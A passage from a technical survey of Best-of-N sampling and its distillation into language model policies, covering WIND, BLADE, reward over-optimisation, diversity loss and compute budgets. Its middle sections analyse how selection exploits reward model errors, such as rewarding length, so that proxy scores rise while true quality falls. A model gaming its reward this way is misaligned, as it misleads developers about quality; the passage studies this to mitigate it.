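The second experiment trained a Pythia policy to summarize Reddit posts, with N = 100 and a separate, larger reward model for evaluation. Variational Best-of-N clearly beat PPO when the trained models sampled at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and performed about the same at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the lower temperatures. Best-of-N sampling itself outperformed every trained policy, so distillation recovered only part of the benefit of selection.

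Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with a version of this method on Gemma 7B, for values of N between 4 and 512, and found that J-BOND had the better trade-off between reward and drift. But to save samples, they replaced the estimated quantiles with J-BOND's $-\log 16$ reward. Against a fixed reference, a response at quantile 0.9 loses to both samples only 1% of the time, so this reward gives very little guidance once the policy has improved. The comparison fairly tests a low-sample variational method, but not the one Amini and colleagues proposed.

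### WIND: repeated selection as a game

If a policy is repeatedly trained on its own best-of-2 responses and copies them perfectly each time, all the probability eventually ends up on the highest-scoring response. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that if each round also pulls the policy back towards the original reference, with suitable mixing weights, the process converges to the equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player tries to choose a policy whose responses have a high log win rate against the other's, with a penalty for drifting from the reference.

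The logarithm makes this game awkward to solve from samples, so WIND (short for win rate dominance) uses the plain win rate. Its solution is a policy that is the best reply to itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}$$

$P(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\pi^*$. The opponent improves along with the policy, so this target favours the top of the ranking more strongly than Best-of-N does. If all scores are distinct and $\beta = 0.1$, the solution beats the reference 90% of the time at a KL divergence of 2.7 nats. Best-of-9 has the same win rate at 1.3 nats.

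Yang and colleagues prove that the two games have nearly the same solution when $\beta$ is small enough. The required $\beta$ depends on the probability of the best response under the reference policy. With 100 equally likely responses, one of which is best, the bound is informative only when $\beta$ is below about 0.0005, and for long texts the limit would be far smaller. In a simulation of that size, the two solutions were already close at $\beta = 0.01$, so the theorem's limit on $\beta$ may be much stricter than necessary. But neither the theorem nor the simulation shows that WIND approximates repeated Best-of-N on language models.

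The practical algorithm draws two responses, $y$ and $y'$, from the current policy $\pi_t$ for each prompt and asks a judge which is better. It then trains the next policy with a squared loss so that, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \approx \frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x) + \beta\eta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \eta\, \hat{P}(y \succ y')}{1+\beta\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat{P}$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses. One verdict is a noisy estimate of $y$'s win rate, but a squared loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average verdict. If $y$ beats 80% of the policy's responses, that average approaches 0.8 over enough comparisons. SPPO, an earlier self-play method, instead estimates the win rate by drawing several responses per prompt and comparing each with the others.

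The exact form of the algorithm is guaranteed to reduce the distance to the solution by a factor of at least $1+\eta\beta$ per round. When $\eta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, this only guarantees that the distance halves every 70 rounds. The sample-based version also has a guarantee, but the number of samples it requires includes a factor of at least $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 485 million for $\beta = 0.1$.

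The experiment ran for three rounds, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round and PairRM as the judge. The table shows the final round.

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

WIND's scores rose or held steady from round to round on all four tests, while those of SPPO and the J-BOND variant fell on some. WIND also ran faster, mainly because it generated fewer responses. The MMLU differences are negligible, and without repeated runs, it is unclear how much the other scores vary by chance. The J-BOND baseline is Yang and colleagues' own variant, so its result may not reflect the original algorithm.

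### Does a fixed target hold the policy back?

A policy that perfectly distils best-of-N sampling from the reference can't outperform that sampling. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Best-of-N* that keeping this target fixed causes two further problems during training. They study recommendation, where a language model writes a list of items and the reward measures the quality of the whole list.

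One problem is that estimated quantiles saturate. If training estimates quantiles from 128 reference responses, any response better than all 128 has an estimated quantile of 1, so the policy gets the same reward for a slightly better response as for a far better one.

The other argument, which is weaker, is that the gradient fades. As the policy improves, its responses concentrate near the top of the reference ranking, where $\log q$ approaches zero, so the reward has less and less influence on the update. But even for a policy that matches Best-of-N exactly, $(N-1)\log q$ averages about −1 for large N, so the reward still distinguishes between responses. Training stops there because the KL penalty balances the reward, as it should at the target. Chen and colleagues also train with GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. This cancels any shrinkage by a common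 factor, although it can't restore differences that saturation has erased.

Their remedy, BLADE, adds the policy's latest responses to the ranking. Besides $M$ reference responses, it counts the $G$ responses in the current group, each with a weight $\tau$:

$$\hat{q}(y) = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}(y) + \tau\, n_{\text{group}}(y)}{M + \tau G}$$

Here $n_{\text{ref}}$ and $n_{\text{group}}$ are the numbers of responses in each set that score lower than $y$. With $M = 128$, $G = 16$ and $\tau = 0.3$, two lists that both outscore every reference response have estimated quantiles of 0.991 and 0.973 if the first outscores 12 lists in its group and the second outscores 4. The fixed method would give both a 1. The group makes up less than 4% of the total weight, but that is enough to break ties. GRPO already generates a group for every prompt, so BLADE needs no additional samples.

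Chen and colleagues tested BLADE on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The results below are NDCG@5 scores for recommending CDs. The score is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the first five.

| Method | Lists generated per user | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 0.0283 |
| Distillation with a fixed target | 1 | 0.0333 |
| Distillation with BLADE | 1 | 0.0410 |
| Best-of-2 at inference | 2 | 0.0380 |
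| Best-of-4 at inference | 4 | 0.0470 |

BLADE scored 23% higher than the fixed target on this dataset, but the same version led by only 2% on the video game dataset and 5% on the book dataset. Recall levelled off early in training with $\tau = 0$, which is the fixed method, but kept rising with $\tau = 0.3$. Much larger values of $\tau$ did worse, because a ranking based on 16 lists is noisy.

These results support using fresh responses, but they don't show that the fixed method reached its ceiling. On test users, it scored well below best-of-2 at inference, the weakest Best-of-N target. It may have saturated on the 4,096 training examples without generalising fully, or lost information because so many lists score the same.

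The criticism applies to variational Best-of-N and BoNBoN, which both use a fixed reference. J-BOND already used a moving anchor as its reference, and Sessa and colleagues had seen progress level off with fixed targets on XSum. BLADE's experiments don't include J-BOND, so it is unclear whether adding fresh responses to the ranking works better than moving the whole reference.

Distillation can become unstable when its target moves. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes a system that samples several actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted long-term reward. Training a new policy to imitate the chosen actions performed much worse than the paper's own method, which learns to filter the candidates. The paper attributes the gap to instability, because the new policy had to imitate choices that kept changing. The reward predictor was still being trained, so the definition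 of a good action changed during training. J-BOND keeps its reward model fixed and moves only the anchor, slowly, which probably makes its target much easier to follow.

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to train the policy for continued use with Best-of-N, as the max@k objective does. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), this allows more varied answers. However, every user question again requires N samples.

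## Reward over-optimisation and loss of diversity under selection

The win rates given so far assume that the reward model ranks responses correctly. A real reward model overrates some responses, and Best-of-N is more likely to select them. Past some point, stronger selection can keep raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls, which is called reward over-optimisation. A policy trained on the selected responses learns from the mistaken choices as well as the good ones.

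### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Let $a_N$ be the expected maximum of N draws from this distribution. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest of N scores averages $\sqrt{2}\,a_N$. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that average, or $a_N/\sqrt{2}$. With N = 16, the selected response scores 2.5 on average, but its true quality averages only 1.25.

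When the reward model's errors are normally distributed, raising N makes the winning response more overrated but also better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state that true quality's share of the gain in score is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the variances of true quality and error. If all errors were normal, more selection would never hurt.

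The reward could also contain a rare, much larger error, where one response in 100 gets a bonus of at least 100 points. The bonus is drawn from a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail (the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential). If a batch contains any such responses, one of them wins, and its true quality is about that of a random response. The winner's average quality is then roughly $0.99^N a_N/\sqrt{2}$.

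| N | Chance that the batch contains a huge error | True quality, normal errors only | True quality with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The damage at very large N comes from the heavy tail of the error distribution, because the response with the largest error is selected whatever its quality. If every huge error were exactly 100 points, selection among the affected responses would depend partly on quality, and the best of 1,024 would have an average quality of about 1.1, still rising with N.

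*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a selector that accepts only responses scoring above a rising threshold, which resembles raising N. If the errors in the scores have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of accepted responses falls back to that of unselected responses. If the errors have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. Both proofs assume that error and quality are independent, which the paper acknowledges seems false in practice.

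They also looked at the tails of the score distributions of real reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring true quality at many values of N would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either Best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

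In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty weight. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

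The Best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with $\log N$, if quality peaked at N = 148, or 4 nats, the gain would not disappear entirely until 16 nats, when N is about 24 million. Nobody draws that many samples to answer a question, but repeated training can reach a similar divergence with far fewer samples. Eight rounds of best-of-8, each copied perfectly by the model, are equivalent to best-of-17-million.

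Larger proxy reward models and more preference data raised the gold score and reduced its decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same improvement. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods optimise.

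If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would always rise, so such errors can't explain its decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer improves the answer.

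DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### Tests on newer models

In the most recent large test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of preference comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score.

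That peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each doubling of the data raised it by less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small for the test to distinguish them. The square root fitted better for the two larger proxies.

Their theory also bears on the choice of N. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, no method can gain more than

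$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method whose gain keeps growing until $K$ reaches about $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$. Since Best-of-N's divergence is close to $\log N - 1$, the useful N should grow somewhere between $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$. A hundred times more preference data would justify 10 to 100 times as many samples. This is only a rough guide, because real comparisons are not arranged as in the construction.

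With weaker reward models, performance can start to decline at a smaller N. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura et al., 2024) reports that performance fell beyond N = 32 when the reward model had little training data. It also cites an earlier experiment in which 25% of the labels were wrong and performance fell after N = 16.

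Faria and Smith compared Best-of-N with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. They drew 1,024 responses per question from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B. Averaged over five benchmarks, Best-of-N with a general-purpose reward model scored 53.5% and voting scored 62.3%. For one open-ended benchmark, voting meant choosing the response most similar to the others. With a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, Best-of-N's error rate also began to rise, but at a larger N.

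### Suboptimal for average reward, optimal for win rate

Two theoretical papers reach what sound like opposite verdicts on Best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures how far its average true reward falls short of that of a good comparison policy $\pi^\star$. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the average of $\pi^\star(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses from the comparison policy $\pi^\star$, and it is large when the reference policy rarely generates the responses that $\pi^\star$ generates. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term, because the samples are more likely to include a good response, but enlarges the second.

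A small example shows where $\sqrt{N}$ comes from. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and one response in 10,000 is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but gets a score of 1 from the reward model. All other responses are scored correctly and have scores below 1. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only $\sqrt{1/10{,}000} = 0.01$, but best-of-10,000 returns a worthless response 63% of the time.

The best compromise is to set N in proportion to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The paper proves that Best-of-N can't do better in general, while another method reduces the shortfall to $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $C$ is close to 1, the shortfall is roughly 0.01 for Best-of-N and 0.001 for the other method.

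Sriraman and Block measure the shortfall in win rate instead. They also replace $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Leaving out logarithms again, their bound is

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term reflects that Best-of-N makes no misjudged response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The second term adds up the probability that $\pi^\star$ gives to responses in excess of N times what the reference policy gives them, which N samples can't reproduce. Their lower bound for any method that only samples and scores has the same form, so Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal among such methods.

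Best-of-N loses less to reward model errors when the goal is win rate rather than average reward, because a win counts the same however large the margin. A comparison policy can get most of its advantage in average reward from rare responses with very high rewards. Best-of-N needs a large N to find such responses, but a large N also makes it more likely to select responses that the reward model badly overrates. Rare high-reward responses add little to win rate, and a small N already wins most comparisons.

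Both papers agree that too large an N does harm. They also agree that when answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate measure the same thing and tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal.

Neither bound is very informative for a typical reward model. If the model misorders 25% of pairs, $N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches 1 at N = 4, which is already the largest possible win-rate shortfall. The worst case assumes that the errors fall on the responses that selection picks.

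### When the winners become training data

If a developer notices over-optimisation when using Best-of-N at inference, they can lower N or replace the reward model, and the next answer will be better. But fine-tuning on the selected responses trains the same errors into the model's weights, where they affect its output even when it generates only one response.

The first table also describes this process. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses have a flaw that the reward model greatly overrates, and that each round of training copies best-of-4 perfectly. The flaw then appears in 4% of responses after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. DPO can spread the flaw faster. In the idealised case where five samples and $\beta = 0.1$ give a target of best-of-41, one round would raise the share from 1% to 34%.

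The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy shifts. When 1% of responses have the flaw, only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs compare a flawed response with a sound one, so the preference data contain little evidence against the flaw. By the third round, half of randomly drawn pairs would make this comparison, but a developer who keeps the old reward model never collects those labels. This may be why human raters in Gulcehre and colleagues' translation experiment preferred the policy from a single Grow step.

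Selection also narrows the policy's output. If the five bread answers start out equally likely and best-of-2 is repeated with perfect copying, the effective number of different answers (the exponential of the entropy) falls from 5 to 4.2, 2.7, 1.7 and 1.1 over four rounds. By then the policy writes answer D 97% of the time. Some narrowing is intended, since the reward model ranks the lost answers lower. But a good answer that the reward model underrates disappears too, and later rounds can't select it.

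As variety shrinks, each round of selection raises the average score by less. If scores start out normally distributed, the first round of best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03 standard deviations, and the next three add 0.74, 0.58 and 0.48.

Few studies measure entropy in real models round by round, so the speed of this narrowing is uncertain. Llama 2 needed a higher sampling temperature after RLHF, and Hy-Embodied's reinforcement-trained model produced narrow output. Both are indirect signs of narrowing, but both cases involved more than selection.

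### Selecting less greedily

Reducing N is the remedy that takes the least compute. It limits how far selection can amplify an error, but it also makes the samples less likely to include a good response. Other methods keep N large and change the rule for selecting a response.

Soft Best-of-N picks each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, so a higher $\tau$ makes the choice less greedy. With $\tau = 1$, it would choose D from the five bread answers 56% of the time and B 25%. With many samples, this approximates the ordinary RLHF solution. Aouad and colleagues tested the same weighting on pools of 8,192 responses, and the peak gold score followed the same $\sqrt{\log M}$ pattern as with Best-of-N, so softer selection does not seem to remove the limit set by the preference data.

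Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain what protection this kind of rule gives. Maximising reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who may lower each score by $\Delta r(y)$, provided that

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta r(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

With $\beta = 1$, the adversary can subtract at most 0.7 points from the score of a response that the reference policy generates half the time, but up to 6.9 points if the policy generates it once in 1,000 attempts. The rule therefore discounts high scores most when the response is rare. The guarantee holds only if the reward model's actual errors stay within these limits.

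*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a more cautious rule that replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. Above a cutoff, a response's probability then grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on school mathematics, compared with single responses from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model, smallest first | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared rule |
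|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The rule substantially improved results with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the others, given margins of error of about one point. The researchers tuned the rule's strength but kept N fixed at 8,192, so a well-chosen smaller N might have closed much of the gap.

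Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule can do much worse on win rate than their simpler alternative, which draws N responses and returns one at random from the top $1/M$. With N = 1,000 and $M = 16$, that means choosing from the best 63. Selection makes no response much more than $M$ times as likely, however large N is, so extra samples stop adding risk. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual choice where N is easy to tune.

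Of these alternatives, only the method of Jinnai and colleagues was tested by its developers as a way to select training data. They add a bonus to each response's score for its average similarity in meaning to the other N − 1 responses, so an unusual response needs a higher score to be selected. They sampled 128 responses per prompt from a Mistral model and ran DPO with the chosen response selected either with or without the bonus. A separate, stronger reward model rated the policies trained with the bonus higher.

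Both versions used the lowest-scoring of 128 responses as the rejected response in each pair, which is a poor choice at that N, so the advantage might differ with better pairs. The bonus also favours typical responses, which could speed up the loss of diversity over repeated rounds. Training ran for only one round, so the results don't show whether this happens.

A bonus based on the response's probability, as in a KL penalty, mostly failed to improve on plain Best-of-N. Jinnai and colleagues point out that probabilities of whole texts are a crude measure of closeness, since two sentences that differ only in "I will" and "I'll" count as entirely different. Ichihara and colleagues found that a simple length adjustment worked about as well as the more complicated bonuses, or better.

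### Better reward models and KL penalties

Averaging several reward models cancels some of their errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presents this as an alternative to training a larger reward model, which may not be feasible. Averaging helps less when the models make the same mistakes, and models trained on the same preference data probably share many errors. In the example with normal errors, suppose all the models share half the error variance. Averaging five of them raises the true quality of a best-of-64 winner from 1.66 to 1.85, against 2.34 for a perfect scorer. Averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 1.91.

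Collecting new labels from the current policy addresses the shared errors too. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and the curve's constants stay the same, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

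The benefit grows with $\log k$, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each iteration, but the improvements began to level off after three. Restarting each iteration from the base policy was most robust, although it left less room for optimisation. Restarting should also restore the diversity that earlier rounds removed.

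Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early in their PPO runs, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Heavy-tailed reward errors could make the KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose the reference policy writes a response scoring 10,000 points once in 100 million attempts. Raising its frequency to one in 1,000 adds 10 points to the average score but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true quality. They note that a bounded reward prevents this. The log quantile used in BoN distillation never exceeds zero, so a response with a huge score gets no more reward than any other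 top-ranked response, although an overrated response can still rank first.

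## What the extra samples cost and when they pay for themselves

Best-of-N generates and scores N responses to get the one or two that training will use. Whether this is worth the computation depends on how much each step takes and on how many queries the trained model will answer.

### A cost formula

For one prompt, the cost of $R$ rounds is

$$C = R\,\big[N(g+s) + m\,u\big]$$

Here $g$ is the cost of generating one response, $s$ the cost of scoring it, and $u$ the cost of training on it. The number of responses used in training, $m$, is 1 for fine-tuning on the winner, 2 for a preference pair, and $N$ for GRPO.

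A forward pass, which runs a prompt and its response through the network once, is a convenient unit of compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt et al., 2026) counts the operations in each step. Generating a response takes about as many operations as one forward pass over the finished text, and so does scoring it with a reward model of the same size. Training on the response takes about as many as three forward passes, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass itself. DPO, GRPO and PPO usually run the reference policy too, which adds one pass. PPO also runs the value network once and then trains it, which adds four more.

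For 16 responses to one prompt, the costs in forward passes are:

| Training | Generation | Scoring | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a pair from an existing dataset | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 35 |
| DPO on the best and worst of 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| GRPO on all 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 96 |
| PPO on all 16 | 16 | 16 | 128 | 160 |

Sampling 16 responses to make a new preference pair, then training on that pair with DPO, takes five times as much compute as training on an existing pair. It still takes less than half as much compute as training on the same 16 responses with GRPO, because DPO trains on only two of them.

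### Why generation takes so long

The table counts operations, but generation takes far more time per operation than the other steps. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model needs 1,000 sequential passes to write a 1,000-token response, while a reward model reads the whole response in a single pass.

GPUs can generate the N responses in parallel because they don't depend on one another. With enough hardware, 16 responses take only as long as the slowest of them. But each response needs its own cache of intermediate results for the tokens so far. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 needs about 1 GB of cache for 2,000 tokens at two bytes per number, or 17 GB for 16 responses. Many newer models have more compact caches. Once the GPUs are full, more samples take longer. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation time in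 GRPO grew in proportion to batch size above a certain threshold, and made up at least half of total training time.

That share varies with response length. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured it at 49% of the time per training step for ordinary responses and 58% for long reasoning. They cite other measurements ranging from 70% to over 90%.

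In an online loop, the update usually has to wait for the longest response in the batch. *BatchGen* (2026) describes batches of 256 responses on 16 GPUs in which the last eight or fewer, each over 40,000 tokens long, took up 30% to 80% of the generation time while most of the hardware sat idle. Offline Best-of-N largely avoids this problem because no update is waiting, so a GPU that finishes early can start on the next prompt.

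### What PPO has to keep in memory

PPO works with four models, and the two that it trains take up most of the memory. For each parameter of the policy and the value network, training stores the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, which commonly add up to 16 bytes. The reward model and reference policy stay frozen and need only their weights, at about 2 bytes per parameter. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

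| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference policy | 252 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reward model, reference policy | 140 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB |
| Fine-tuning on winners | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These totals leave out the response caches and the intermediate results that training stores for computing gradients. Even without them, PPO would need at least four 80 GB GPUs, while the other methods would need two. Developers can reduce the totals by training with LoRA or by moving the frozen models to other machines.

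Offline Best-of-N also uses a reward model, but not during training. The policy can generate all the responses, then the reward model can score them, and training can start after that. Generation and scoring each need only 14 GB for weights, so they can run on smaller GPUs.

### When training costs less than selecting every answer

Best-of-N at deployment requires $N(g+s)$ compute for every query. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) gives this as the method's main drawback. Training on Best-of-N data takes more compute at the start, but each query then needs only one response.

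Suppose a developer draws 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts and runs DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. At 40 forward passes per prompt, this takes 800,000 forward passes. Answering a query takes 32 forward passes with best-of-16 and one with the trained policy. If the trained policy is as good as best-of-16, it saves 31 forward passes per query, so the savings match the compute used for sampling and training after 800,000/31, or about 25,800 queries.

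When N is large, the break-even point is close to the number of training prompts, because making the data for one prompt takes about as much compute as answering one query with Best-of-N. With N = 64, it would be about 21,400 queries. The break-even point is higher when N is small, at about 45,700 queries for N = 4, because the fixed compute for the update is then large compared with the saving per query. Slower generation has little effect, since it increases both the compute needed for training and the compute saved per query. If generating a response took five times as much compute as scoring it, the break-even point would be about 22,900 queries.

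The quality of the trained policy matters much more. Dong and colleagues' policies fell well short of best-of-32 sampling from the starting model, and Amini and colleagues' distilled policies didn't match Best-of-N either. If the trained policy is only as good as best-of-$k$, the fair alternative is to run best-of-$k$ on every query, which is cheaper. For $P$ training prompts, the break-even number of queries is then

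$$Q = \frac{P\,C}{k(g+s) - g}$$

| Trained policy is as good as | Saving per query | Break-even, one round | Break-even, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| best-of-16 | 31 | 25,800 | 77,400 |
| best-of-4 | 7 | 114,300 | 342,900 |
| best-of-2 | 3 | 266,700 | 800,000 |

A service with a million queries a day would recover the training compute in any of these cases within a day. A research group that only wants to answer the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2 should use Best-of-N directly, which takes about 26,000 forward passes. The example leaves out failed runs, tuning, and repeating the work for each new base model. A developer who needs best-of-16 quality, but whose trained policy reaches only best-of-4, has to keep selecting among samples at deployment, however much compute training takes.

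### Measured budgets: DMAPO

Three recent papers report how much compute their training runs used. The GPUs, models and datasets differed, so the totals are comparable only within each paper.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a very strict selection method, DMAPO, in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. Mistral 7B wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter judge rated each response for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth looked for flaws in its reasoning. DMAPO kept a response only if the three ratings roughly agreed and were all high or all low. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses (3.45%) passed, and these became the good and bad examples for KTO.

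Generation took 6.4 hours of A100 GPU time, scoring 6.8 and training 0.6, for a total of 13.8. Generation and scoring together used about 96% of the total, or roughly 25 GPU-seconds for each response that passed. Scoring took longer than generation because every response needed four judgements from a model slightly larger than the policy. One small reward model would have used much less GPU time.

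DPO on 10,000 existing pairs took 2.0 hours, compared with 6.5 for REINFORCE++ (a variant of REINFORCE) and 12.0 for SPPO. The DPO figure excludes the work of generating and labelling the pairs, which came from a public dataset, so it applies only to developers who already have suitable data.

The extra hours were probably not worth it. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model scored 7.41 before training, 7.08 after DPO and 7.50 after DMAPO. A Llama model scored 7.85 before training and 7.80 after DMAPO.

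### Measured budgets: Ultra-DPO

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) combines DPO on human preference pairs with online training on the policy's own responses. It scores those responses with the log-ratios that DPO already computes, so it needs no separate reward model. The paper trains Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data using four H100 GPUs, and its budget excludes the supervised fine-tuning that all the methods shared.

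| Method | Reward model (GPU-hours) | Policy (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 18.70 | 18.70 |
| Ultra-DPO | 0 | 27.88 | 27.88 |
| GRPO | 12.54 | 18.06 | 30.60 |
| PPO | 12.54 | 45.57 | 58.11 |

Ultra-DPO used about 49% more computation than offline DPO, 8.9% less than GRPO and 52% less than PPO. It used less than GRPO only because it doesn't train a reward model. For a developer who already has one, GRPO would take 18.06 GPU-hours, compared with 27.88 for Ultra-DPO. PPO would still use the most computation.

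These runs capped responses at 256 tokens, which kept the compute for generation low. GRPO's policy training took slightly less time than DPO's, even though it generated four responses per prompt. GRPO would probably lose this advantage if responses included long reasoning.

The budget also covers only one run of each method. He et al. list search settings that allow 100 combinations for Ultra-DPO, 24 for DPO and 15 each for GRPO and PPO. A developer who had to tune Ultra-DPO from scratch could easily spend more on the search than the method saves.

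### Equal rounds or equal GPU-hours?

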